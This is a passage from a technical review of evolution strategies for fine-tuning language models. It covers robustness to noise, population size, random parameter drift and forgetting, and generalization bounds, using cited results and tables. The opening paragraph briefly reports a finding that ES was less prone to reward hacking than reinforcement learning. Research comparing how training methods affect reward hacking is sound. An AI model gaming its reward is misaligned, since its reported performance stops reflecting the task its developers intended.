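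The model also tolerated the noise well before ES training but not after it, so the pursuit of higher reward outweighed any preference for flatness. ES could still have ended somewhere flatter than another method would have. Testing this would require training the same model with GRPO to the same score and adding the same noise, or repeating the ES run with several values of σ. Qiu and colleagues report that ES was less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning when they rewarded short answers, which fits a preference for broad solutions but could have other causes.

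Measuring the Hessian trace would give a direct estimate of the penalty, but the studies of ES on language models only make assumptions about curvature. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) chose not to measure the full set of curvatures in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. To explain why ES tolerates large learning rates, Cho and Han assume a billion parameters with about 100 important directions. Their average curvature of 0.2 would make the trace 200 million and the penalty 100 at σ = 0.001, but accuracy can fall by at most 1.

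Curvature can be estimated more reliably from the gap between the unperturbed model's score and the average score of its perturbed copies. If the score is roughly quadratic over the range of the perturbations, the trace of the Hessian has a magnitude of twice that gap divided by σ². A gap of 0.05 at σ = 0.001 would mean a trace of 100,000, or about 0.000014 per parameter on average in a model with seven billion parameters. A noticeable penalty can therefore come from many directions that are each almost flat.

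### Why thirty copies are enough

With 30 copies and seven billion parameters, almost all of each update is noise. For every unit the centre moves uphill, it moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. That much noise seems as if it should ruin the model, and for decades researchers expected the necessary population to grow with the number of parameters.

The formula for the expected gain shows why it need not. Moving sideways costs nothing where the landscape is flat. An update helps on average as long as

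N > α · Tr(Q) / (2ρ|g|)

This condition doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Adding a billion parameters that have no effect on the reward would leave Tr(Q) unchanged, so 30 copies would work as well as before. A larger population reduces the sideways movement, but this helps little once the damage from that movement is small. Dailey and colleagues checked this by computing 30 separate updates at each of several population sizes. On Sudoku, the average improvement levelled off at about 30 copies, while the updates kept getting shorter as the population grew.

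Liang and colleagues had already proposed that language models have only a few directions with substantial curvature, and that the number of these directions does not grow in proportion to model size. They tested perturbed copies of Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and measured how much the best of N copies improved on school maths, science questions and a test of common-sense reasoning. At σ = 0.0003, the gains slowed beyond 30 or 40 copies, and larger models did not need more copies to reach that point.

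The slowdown is weak evidence, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, because the best score in any random sample rises more and more slowly as the sample grows. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 30 is 2.0 above and the best of 100 is 2.5 above. The curves also looked alike across a fourteenfold range of model sizes, which is stronger evidence. If improvement had required one particular direction, larger models would have needed many more copies.

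If only a few directions were curved, we would also have to read the noise lengths differently. With σ = 0.0015, the whole noise vector in a four-billion-parameter model is 95 units long, but its part within 100 curved directions is only about 0.015 units long. The preference for robust parameters would then apply to those 100 directions and have almost no bearing on the rest of the solution.

Directions with slight curvature can still reduce the reward over a long training run. Liang and colleagues saw the training reward rise and then fall under both ES and GRPO when they kept the settings fixed. They reproduced this with ES on a toy landscape of 128 directions, 16 of them steep and the rest nearly flat. Progress in the steep directions raised the reward quickly at first. Random movement then built up in the nearly flat ones until its harm outweighed those gains, and smaller populations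 lost more.

The population ES needs also depends on how it handles the scores. Cho and Han trained with only two mirrored pairs per update and a reward for right answers. With normalised scores, accuracy fell towards zero for all three model sizes on both tasks. When they used the raw score differences instead, none of the runs collapsed. Five of the six combinations improved, and the smallest model held steady on school maths.

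With two pairs, normalisation always turns the two differences into +1 and −1, so a single lucky answer produces as large an update as a clear improvement. Without normalisation, the differences shrink when there is little to learn, and so do the steps. The usual population of 30 may therefore be partly a consequence of normalisation. That figure also applies to models that are already competent at the task, whereas Sarkar and colleagues found that training a language model from scratch needed large populations.

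### The neighbourhood of a pretrained model

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a huge amount of text, and the parameter settings near such a model are unusual. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) added noise with σ = 0.005 to the parameters of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and counted how many of 500 perturbed versions did at least as well as the original.

| Task | Smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) | Largest model (32 billion parameters) |
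|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0% | 64% |
| Countdown | 8% | 60% |

The noise vector in the largest model is almost 900 units long, yet most of the perturbed models performed no worse on these tasks. Large pretrained models are therefore very robust to random noise even before ES training, so their robustness afterwards may come from their size and pretraining. Any test of the preference has to compare the ES-trained model with its starting point or with a model trained from the same start by another method.

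Gan and Isola call these surroundings a thicket. Their training method relies on the thicket and takes no update steps. It draws thousands of random perturbations, keeps the best 50 and chooses each answer by a vote among their outputs. The method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same training compute. However, it needs 50 runs of the model per question, and the other methods also improve with voting.

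Part of the gain is superficial. For a three-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, 19.0 percentage points of the improvement came from problems that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from problems that it had got wrong. A high count of improving neighbours may therefore partly reflect many small changes that fix the same formatting error.

Gan and Isola also ranked 500 of the perturbed models on seven tasks, including maths, programming, chemistry and story writing, and found that those that did well on one task often did badly on others. This pattern was stronger in larger models. They point out that pretraining averages over many tasks, so its loss can be flat while the accuracy on each task rises and falls steeply.

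They reproduced the pattern in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When they trained it on many kinds of curve, randomly perturbing its parameters produced widely varied predictions, some of which fitted a new curve better. When they trained it only on straight lines, the perturbed networks all made similar predictions.

Flatness is thus specific to a task. When ES fine-tunes a model on Countdown, it averages only the Countdown score over the cloud, so the centre could settle where noise barely affects Countdown but harms performance on chemistry. Starting in a thicket also helps explain the trend in the Sudoku runs. Many neighbours of the pretrained model score at least as well as it does, so noise lowers the score little on average. As training uses up the easy improvements, the centre comes to score higher than its neighbours, and noise lowers its score more.

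### Noise in the activations

ES usually adds noise to a network's parameters, but node perturbation adds it to the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes the basic procedure, which runs the network once normally and once with noisy activations, then compares the losses.

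*Dust* (Dahal, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to training transformers from scratch. The method adds separate noise at every token, so each token acts as a member of the population and a single run of the model tests them all. Dahal and colleagues extrapolate that Dust is 1,000 to 10,000 times as efficient as EGGROLL from a million tokens upwards. It was competitive with backpropagation and did better in several settings with large populations and much more computation. A model with 243 million parameters also beat one 120 times smaller at most population sizes, which is more evidence that larger networks don't need larger populations.

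Dust smooths over activations, so any preference it has is for networks that tolerate disturbed activations. This can rank solutions differently. Take the earlier policy whose action is y·z and should equal 1, and treat it as a network with two layers. The first layer produces the activation y, and the second multiplies it by z. Noise with standard deviation 0.1 lowers the average reward by these amounts:

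| Where the noise goes | y = 1, z = 1 | y = 10, z = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both parameters | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| The activation between the layers | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Parameter noise favours the balanced solution, but activation noise favours the unbalanced one, where a large activation makes the noise relatively small and a small second weight shrinks it further. Transformers rescale their activations between layers, which limits how much they can reduce the effect of noise this way, but low sensitivity to one kind of noise doesn't guarantee low sensitivity to the other.

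Dust also draws new noise for each token, so the noise's effects can partly cancel, as with action noise. A network that tolerates this noise might still fail when its weights change.

Dust may have little preference of either kind in practice. Dahal and colleagues found that its gradient estimates align more closely with backpropagation's as the population grows, and stay well aligned in training runs of up to a billion tokens. The closer the alignment, the less smoothing can change where training ends up. Smoothing could explain why Dust sometimes beat backpropagation, but Dahal and colleagues suggest another explanation, that gradient methods explore the loss landscape poorly and a search with enough computation can do better.

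## Drift in directions the reward does not constrain

Nearly all of each ES update is random. One such step makes little difference, but the steps add up to a long random walk. This drift is separate from the preference for robust parameters, although both come from the noise. The preference comes from the smoothed objective and would remain with an unlimited population. Drift occurs because ES estimates the slope with only a few copies, and it would occur even in the linearised regime, where the preference fades.

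### How far a network drifts

Take one parameter that has no effect on the reward. A single update changes it by

(α/N) · Σ zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the noise this parameter received in copy i. The z-scores are independent of this noise because the parameter doesn't affect the reward. The weighted sum therefore averages zero, and its variance is Σ zᵢ². Normalising the scores makes Σ zᵢ² equal to N whatever the rewards were, so the parameter's change has a variance of α²/N. Every update draws new noise, so over T updates the variances add up to α²T/N. If almost all d parameters behave like this one, the expected squared distance from the starting point is

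E |θ_T − θ₀|² = α²Td/N

Quadrupling the number of updates doubles how far the network drifts, while quadrupling the number of copies halves it. The formula for this distance doesn't include the rewards, so the network would drift just as far if they were random. Gradient descent, by contrast, doesn't move a parameter whose gradient is zero.

William Hoy, Binxu Wang and Xu Pan derived this formula in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* and tested it on Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters. They trained the model on four tasks in turn, with 100 updates per task, N = 30, σ = 0.0015 and α = 0.00075. They also trained it with GRPO and measured how far each method moved it from the original.

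| After training on | Predicted ES distance | Measured ES distance | GRPO distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Maths | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Reading questions | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction uses only the settings and the model's size, so it could have been made before training began. In longer runs of 500 updates on one task, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for Qwen3-4B and 2.4% faster for Llama-3.2-3B, which is from another model family. With GRPO, the model stopped moving away from its starting parameters after about 50 steps.

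The main exceptions were the normalisation layers, which rescale the activations and hold a tiny share of the parameters. In the Llama model, most of these layers moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as we would expect if the reward constrains them.

A network can drift along a direction that isn't perfectly flat. In a direction with curvature λ, each update removes on average a fraction ασλ/s of the distance to the best value, where s is the standard deviation of the copies' rewards. If s is 0.02, then with the settings above a curvature of 1 removes about 0.006% of the distance per update, which is negligible over 100 updates. The pull toward the best value becomes noticeable in that time only when the curvature reaches about 100.

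*Hyper-ES* (2026) also proves that irrelevant movements accumulate, and argues that they make plain ES ineffective and unstable for language models. The claim that plain ES is ineffective is hard to reconcile with the results of Hoy and colleagues, whose model learned all four tasks while drifting almost exactly as far as the formula predicts.

### Similar accuracy, different updates

Hoy and colleagues gave both methods 200 training examples per task. They chose the settings after trying several for each method, and turned off the penalty that GRPO often includes for departing from the original model. These are the accuracies when they trained a separate model on each task:

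| Task | Original model | GRPO | ES, 100 updates | ES, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Maths | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| Reading questions | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

ES needed about 3.7 times as much computation as GRPO for 100 updates and 11 times as much for 300, so the table doesn't show that ES is more efficient.

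ES with 300 updates per task clearly damaged earlier skills when one model was trained on the four tasks in turn. With 100 updates the damage was smaller but uneven. Over three runs, average Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 74.5% just after Countdown training to 64.9% at the end, and the final results had a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Under GRPO it rose from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with the Llama model, Countdown accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES but did not fall under GRPO.

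They also tested skills that neither method had trained. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, ES's score fell at every stage, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO's rose to 78.3%. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, ES's score rose from 79.7% to 81.9%, while GRPO's fell to 78.4%. The MMLU result is more reliable because MMLU has 14,042 questions and IFEval has only 541 prompts. The sampling error of a single IFEval score is about 1.7 points, similar in size to the changes.

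ES also changed the model's answers on tasks it was not being trained on at the time. Hoy and colleagues measured this with the KL divergence, which is zero if a model's output probabilities stay the same and grows as they change. Training on maths changed the outputs on the reading questions by a median of 0.17 under ES and 0.01 under GRPO, across three runs. Some of the side effects were useful, such as a rise in chemistry accuracy under ES from 63% to about 69% before chemistry training began.

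The ES and GRPO updates were almost perpendicular, as we would expect when one is mostly random. But when Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of the two final models in various proportions, accuracy changed smoothly, with no region of poor performance between them, and some mixtures were more accurate than both originals.

Most random directions around a large model are nearly flat for any one task, so a path made mostly of random movement would look flat whether or not the method favoured broad regions. The long distance and smooth path therefore do not show that ES had found an unusually broad region. The lack of a barrier along the path also counts against the idea that the methods had settled on separate peaks, one sharp and one broad.

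The lower scores on other tests also look like the effect of random noise. When Hoy and colleagues moved the model along the ES update, its scores on MMLU and IFEval fell about as fast as they did along a random direction. Scores fell faster along the GRPO update, but that update was only about a hundredth as long.

When α is half of σ and each update uses N copies, it takes 4N updates for the drift to become as long as the noise in a single copy, or 120 updates with 30 copies. ES therefore exposes every skill in the model to a parameter change about as large as the training noise, but it selects for tolerance to such changes only on the training task.

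### Forgetting, or drift that can reverse

Abdi, Gupta and colleagues gave the strongest warning about these side effects in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). Catastrophic forgetting means that a network loses old skills as it learns a new one. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 200 Countdown problems for up to 500 updates, with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. They tracked an older skill with HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description.

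Countdown accuracy under ES was close to its maximum after about 200 updates. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best value, while under GRPO it stayed stable. ES moved the parameters about a thousand times as far as GRPO did. It changed most of them, whereas about 95% of GRPO's changes were smaller than one millionth. Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size and density of the ES update. However, distance and forgetting both grew with training time, so a single run in which they rise together is weak evidence that distance alone caused the forgetting.

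In *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more models and tests, keeping the same ES settings and using a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for most of the work. In one Countdown run, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over the first 300 updates and had returned to its original level after 500. They therefore describe the effect as drift in performance rather than irreversible forgetting.

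GRPO could also cause forgetting. Training with it on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, greatly reduced accuracy on school maths. Across two training tasks and several models, the median change on other tasks was −2.5 points for ES and +0.3 for GRPO, but both methods produced large gains and losses in individual cases.

The score recovered even though the random walk kept taking the model further from its original parameters. This is possible because a test score may depend on only a few features of the model, and those can drift back by chance. The scoring of HellaSwag may exaggerate such swings. Schweighofer and colleagues took the first digit from 0 to 3 in the output as the answer, so a model that mentioned another option before giving the right one would lose the point even though it could still answer correctly.

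A developer also can't count on accuracy recovering by the end of training. Over three runs with 30 copies, HellaSwag accuracy ended 8.2 points down on average, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Some runs recover and others don't, as expected of a random walk.

Schweighofer and colleagues then changed the population size and kept the other settings fixed, which is the best test of whether drift causes the losses:

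| Population | Change on Countdown | Average change on six other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | +45.3 | −5.2 |
| 128 | +48.6 | −0.6 |
| 256 | +48.4 | +0.3 |

A larger population should reduce the drift without changing the smoothed objective, and when the population was increased, the losses on other tasks almost vanished. On Countdown, the training task, a population of 128 gained only about three points more than a population of 30, and increasing it to 256 brought no further gain. A population large enough to learn the training task may therefore be too small to prevent losses on other tasks.

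### Pulling the parameters back

Running 256 copies costs more than eight times as much as running 30. Schweighofer and colleagues offer a cheaper remedy, Anchored Weight Decay, which moves the parameters slightly back towards their original values θ₀ after every update:

θ ← θ − αλ(θ − θ₀)

Here λ is the strength of the pull towards θ₀, not a curvature. Ordinary weight decay pulls the parameters towards zero, which would damage a trained model. Pulling them towards θ₀ opposes drift in every direction, while the reward still moves them in the directions that matter for the task.

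With λ = 10 and α = 0.0005, each update removes 0.5% of the distance travelled. In a flat direction, this decay balances the random steps once the model has drifted about as far as it would in 100 updates without decay. After 500 updates, the model should be about 45% as far from its start as it would be without decay. A population of 128 should give 48%, and the two runs did end up at similar distances in the experiment.

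Anchored Weight Decay reduced the average loss on the other tasks from 5.2 points to 1.0, while the gain on Countdown fell from 45.3 to 43.8. A second version, which moves each parameter back by a fixed amount, did about as well. Both added only 1–2% to the running time. If λ was too large, the model learned less of the new task.

The anchored model still moved more than ten times as far as the GRPO model, but the two models' outputs on other tasks changed by similar amounts. Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the length of an update alone doesn't determine how much a model forgets. The decay might also weaken the preference for robust parameters, because it resists both the random walk and any slow movement towards a flatter region.

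### Whether a small part of the update does the work

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, argue that a large drift need not cause broad forgetting. They trained three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters for two passes over the full GSM8K training set. They trained a fourth model, already specialised in reasoning, for one pass over harder maths problems. They gave ES and GRPO equal computation, using 32 copies of the model for ES and 8 answers per problem for GRPO. The ES models ended 41 to 44 times as far from their starting points as the GRPO models.

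To see which changes mattered, they reset the smallest ones to zero and tested the models again. In the two smaller GSM8K models, resetting 78–79% of the changed parameters cost at most 0.4 points:

| Model | Original | Full ES update | About 78% reset | About 92% reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3% | 73.4% | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.7% | 81.7% | 81.6% | 78.4% |

Ba and colleagues conclude that the gains come from a sparse set of larger changes. The reasoning model gave a similar result. The seven-billion-parameter model can't be used to test this because ES had slightly lowered its accuracy, from 91.8% to 91.0%. Resetting the small changes restored its original accuracy, which suggests that drift had done some harm.

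The sizes of the changes look like ordinary drift. In the seven-billion-parameter model, 25% of the changes were no larger than 0.00025, 48% no larger than 0.0005, 78% no larger than 0.001 and 93% no larger than 0.0015. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.0008 gives 25%, 47%, 79% and 94%, and the drift formula predicts a standard deviation of about 0.0007.

The resetting test is also weaker evidence for a special subset of parameters than it seems, because most of the gain could survive the resetting without one. Suppose the useful movement is spread evenly over all the parameters, as a tiny addition to each random change. A change is more likely to be large when its useful and random parts point the same way. If the random changes follow a bell curve, the largest 21% of the changes would therefore contain about two-thirds of the useful movement. Keeping a random 21% of the changes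 instead would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The largest changes are better evidence that some parameters are special. The largest in the Llama model was 0.0117, far beyond what a bell curve of this width would produce. Of the model's 100 largest, 72 were in normalisation layers, where Hoy and colleagues also found departures from the random walk.

### One answer or thirty-two

Ba and colleagues judged the models partly by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high Pass@32 means that the model can find the right answer somewhere among its attempts. These are the averages over GSM8K and five other tests:

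| Model | Measure | Original | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pass@1 | 41.0% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
| | Pass@32 | 80.2% | 79.9% | 80.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Pass@1 | 44.1% | 47.1% | 45.9% |
| | Pass@32 | 78.6% | 77.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Pass@1 | 60.1% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| | Pass@32 | 83.0% | 81.5% | 83.1% |

GRPO was better at getting the answer right the first time, while ES could still produce a wider range of correct answers. GRPO fell below the original model on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Ba and colleagues connect this with a loss of variety, since GRPO makes rewarded answers more likely and concentrates the model's output probabilities on fewer of them.

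They also offer a mathematical reason why ES might help. Suppose two copies solve a problem with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6. If each makes one attempt, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68. If a single model with the average probability, 0.4, makes two attempts, that probability is 0.64. A varied population therefore covers more problems. But developers deploy only the centre, and the proof extends this advantage to the centre only if the update preserves enough of the population's success.

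A simpler explanation may apply to the GSM8K runs. In those runs, ES scored only each copy's most likely answer, so the reward did not directly constrain the probabilities of other answers.

However, pass@32 is a poor measure of forgetting. On GPQA, a test of science questions with four options, 32 random guesses would include the right answer at least once 99.99% of the time, which is better than any of the models did. A model that had lost scientific knowledge and become less certain could therefore score higher. On ordinary accuracy, the average change over the five tests other than GSM8K was 0.0, +1.4 and −0.5 points for the three ES models, and +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 for the GRPO models. GRPO did better on this measure, though the ES results are far from catastrophic forgetting.

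### Why the studies disagree

The drift formula accounts for much of the disagreement. Dividing the squared distance by d and taking the square root gives the typical drift per parameter, α√(T/N), which we can compare across models of different sizes:

| Study | α | Updates | N | Drift per parameter | Change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 0.00075 | 400 | 30 | 0.0027 | MMLU down 3.7 points |
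| Abdi and colleagues | 0.0005 | 500 | 30 | 0.0020 | HellaSwag down about 10% from its best |
| Schweighofer and colleagues | 0.0005 | 500 | 30 | 0.0020 | Average down 5.2 points |
| The same, larger population | 0.0005 | 500 | 256 | 0.0007 | Average up 0.3 points |
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.00025 | About 230 | 32 | 0.0007 | Average between −0.5 and +1.4 points |

The runs of Ba and colleagues drifted only about a third as far per parameter as those of Abdi and colleagues. They drifted as far as ES did with the largest population in the study by Schweighofer and colleagues, where the model also lost almost none of its other skills. The studies used different models and tests, so the table doesn't establish a safe limit on drift. But the results all fit a pattern in which ES mostly spares other skills unless the drift is long.

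Ba and colleagues prefer the explanation that Abdi and colleagues' model may have overfitted, because it trained on the same 200 examples over and over, whereas GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems. Overfitting may have contributed, but Schweighofer and colleagues also used 200 examples and removed most of the losses by enlarging the population or anchoring the parameters.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Abdi and colleagues tracked only one older skill, and Schweighofer and colleagues found that HellaSwag scores varied widely from run to run. GRPO's penalty for departing from the original model is a less likely cause of the difference between the methods, because Hoy and colleagues turned it off and the GRPO-trained model still kept its MMLU score.

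A developer can estimate the drift before training and reduce it with a smaller learning rate, fewer updates, more copies or an anchor. These studies all measured skills such as maths, reading and general knowledge. Schweighofer and colleagues left open whether anchoring also preserves a model's safety training, which the training reward may constrain as little as it constrains those skills.

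## Whether robust parameters generalize better

A network generalizes when it does well on examples it did not see in training. Since the 1990s, many researchers have expected flat solutions to generalize better than sharp ones. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual intuition. New examples give a slightly different loss landscape from the training examples, as if the surface had shifted. After the shift, a network in a wide valley is still close to the bottom, but a network in a narrow one is partway up the wall.

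Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) recount another argument in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. A flat solution still works with rounded parameters, so it takes fewer digits to write down. A network that takes few digits to write down can't have memorised much about its training examples.

If either argument held in general, ES should produce networks that generalize better than others with the same training score.

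### A guarantee for noisy networks

PAC-Bayes theory turns the information argument into a guarantee ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1, like the share of wrong answers, and training uses n examples drawn at random. Before looking at them, we fix a Gaussian cloud of networks with noise scale σ around some starting parameters θ₀. Training then moves the centre of the cloud to θ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

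test loss of the cloud ≤ training loss of the cloud + √( (D + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

Both losses are averages over the cloud, and

D = |θ − θ₀|² / (2σ²)

D is the KL divergence between the two clouds, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) points out that the bound holds no matter how θ is chosen during training. But θ₀ must not depend on the training examples, so a pretrained model can serve as θ₀ only if its pretraining data did not include them.

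If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, maximising the smoothed objective is the same as minimising the training loss of the cloud, so ES minimises that loss directly. However, ES does not account for D, and its random drift increases D with every update.

We can work out the bound for the Countdown runs in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, where ES moved the model 87 units and GRPO moved it 1. There were 200 training examples, σ was 0.0015, and we can set δ to 0.05:

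| Distance moved | D, in nats | Amount added to the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| 87.28 (ES) | 1,690,000,000 | 2,057 |
| 1.00 (GRPO) | 222,000 | 24 |
| 0.02 | 89 | 0.49 |

The loss can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound is uninformative for both models. It would only be informative if the model had moved no more than a few hundredths of a unit.

Increasing the noise σ doesn't help if the learning rate α rises in proportion. When α = σ/2, the drift formula gives D ≈ Td/(8N) for T updates, d parameters and N copies, which doesn't depend on σ.

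Most of the ES model's drift is random, so a large D doesn't mean that the model has memorised its training examples. With the random seeds fixed, the final model depends on those examples only through the copies' scores. If each score is the number of right answers out of 200, it has 201 possible values. A run of 100 updates with 30 copies uses 3,000 scores, so it can end in at most 201³⁰⁰⁰ different models. Identifying one takes about 15,900 nats, roughly a hundred-thousandth of D. The resulting bound adds 6.3 to the training loss, which is still too much to be useful but less than the 24 calculated from GRPO's distance. The distance a model has moved is therefore a poor guide to how much it has overfitted.

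The bound also applies to the whole cloud of perturbed parameters, while developers deploy only its centre. To extend the bound to the centre, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (2020), which introduced SAM, assumes that adding noise to the parameters does not lower the test error. According to the paper, this should hold for finished networks, though not for every network. The assumption is plausible for language models trained with ES, since noise lowered their scores on the training task.

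Such bounds are more useful when training minimises both parts. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) treats each environment as one training example and chooses control policies by minimising the whole bound. The bound guarantees a level of average performance in new environments. To limit forgetting, some researchers pull the parameters back towards θ₀ after each update. This amounts to a penalty on |θ − θ₀|², so it brings ES closer to minimising the whole bound.

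*Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) derives a related bound for networks that must work under weight noise. More training noise raises the training loss of the cloud of perturbed parameters but shrinks the part of the bound that depends on the size of the weights. The bound can therefore be tightest when the noise is larger during training than during use.

### The same function can be sharp or flat

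Dinh and colleagues raised the more basic objection that flatness isn't a property of the function a network computes. They considered networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 multiplies its output by 10, so if we multiply all the weights into a layer of ReLUs by 10 and divide all the weights out of it by 10, the network computes the same function.

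Take a network with one ReLU, whose output is v · max(0, w · x). It has one training example, with input 1 and correct output 2, and its loss is half the squared error. These three settings all fit the example perfectly:

| w | v | Output for x = 3 | Hessian trace | Average loss with noise of 0.1 on each weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 100.04 | About 0.5 |
| 1.414 | 1.414 | 6 | 4 | About 0.02 |
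| 10 | 0.2 | 6 | 100.04 | About 0.5 |

The three networks give the same output for every input, so they generalize equally well, yet one is 25 times as flat as the others when measured by the trace. Dinh and colleagues prove that if a minimum of such a network has any curvature, we can find an equivalent minimum whose largest eigenvalue is as big as we like. Some researchers instead measure flatness by the volume of the surrounding region where the loss stays low. By that measure, every minimum of these networks is infinitely flat.

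Transformers can be rescaled too. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that attention multiplies query weights by key weights, so enlarging one set and shrinking the other by the same factor leaves the model's output unchanged. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) reviews generalization bounds based on flatness and notes that some are still sensitive to rescaling.

This matters for ES because ES adds noise of the same absolute size to every parameter. In the example above, ES could improve its smoothed objective by moving from the first setting to the second, just as it balanced the two lists that have to multiply to 1. The network would become much more robust to parameter noise without changing its behaviour, so its accuracy on new examples would stay the same.

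Rebalancing of this kind probably doesn't explain the results on small control tasks. Nisioti and colleagues scaled the noise to the size of the weights in each layer, which cancels out any rescaling between layers, and their ES networks still tolerated more noise than PPO's on all four tasks. The walking robot's network used tanh units, and rescaling their inputs changes the function. The question is open for language models, because the studies that measured the damage from noise added the same amount of noise to every parameter.

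### Measures that rescaling can't change

Many researchers have responded by redefining sharpness. Andriushchenko and colleagues study adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its size. With noise equal to 10% of each weight, all three settings in the table have an average loss of 0.04.

Other proposals combine the curvatures differently. Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, use a soft rank of the Hessian, which roughly counts the directions with substantial curvature instead of adding up the curvatures. They show that it captures the expected gap between training and test loss in large samples if the network's confidence matches its accuracy and some further conditions hold. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes another measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalization.

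ES doesn't minimise any of these measures directly. Even if one of them predicted test error perfectly, a network with a low average loss under equal noise could still score badly on it.

### Comparing sharpness with test error

Early comparisons suggested that flat solutions generalize better. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) describes two influential ones. In one, larger batches tended to produce both sharper solutions and higher generalization error. The other, a large study from 2020, compared many possible predictors of generalization and found that those based on sharpness correlated with it most strongly. But Andriushchenko and colleagues note that this kind of evidence came from small image datasets, and that critics of the 2020 study thought its method could hide cases where a predictor failed.

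Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured adaptive sharpness in larger and more modern networks. They tested whether sharpness correlates with test error, and also whether a weaker pattern holds, in which the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper of any two networks always has the higher test error and −1 if it always has the lower.

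| Networks | What differed between them | Relation between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a large image collection | Augmentation, weight decay and other settings | Close to zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image and text model, nearly all fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate and other settings | No useful relation on ImageNet, negative on unusual images |
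| 50 BERT language models fine-tuned to compare sentences | Only the random seed | At most 0.04 |
| ResNets (convolutional networks) trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and use of SAM | Strong among networks with the same augmentation, but 0.30 or −0.36 overall, depending on the measure |
| Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same | No strong positive relation, and −0.68 by one measure |

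None of these settings supported even the weaker pattern. The BERT models are especially relevant because they had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test examples, but their accuracy on one set of deliberately tricky sentences ranged from 5% to 55%. Sharpness did not predict which models did better on those sentences.

The learning rate probably explains the CLIP results. Models fine-tuned with a higher learning rate tended to be flatter, but they also moved further from the features of the original model, which had learned from a much larger dataset and coped better with unusual images, so accuracy tended to fall as flatness rose. A model trained with ES might likewise become flatter on its training task while drifting away from useful skills, although most of its drift is random.

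The table shows results for worst-case sharpness, whereas ES responds to the average over random perturbations. But average-case measures didn't predict test error consistently either.

### Why no single measure works

Andriushchenko and colleagues also analysed a simple model in which the right measure of sharpness depends on the data. The model multiplies each input by a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, and adds up the results. With suitably scaled noise, average-case sharpness is the sum of the sizes of these products, while worst-case sharpness is the size of the largest one. If only a few inputs matter, a small sum is a good sign of generalization, because it favours solutions that ignore the other inputs. If all the inputs matter about equally, a small maximum is a better sign.

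They trained 200 of these networks on a task in which only a tenth of the inputs mattered. The scaled Hessian trace had a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, and the plain trace correlated less strongly.

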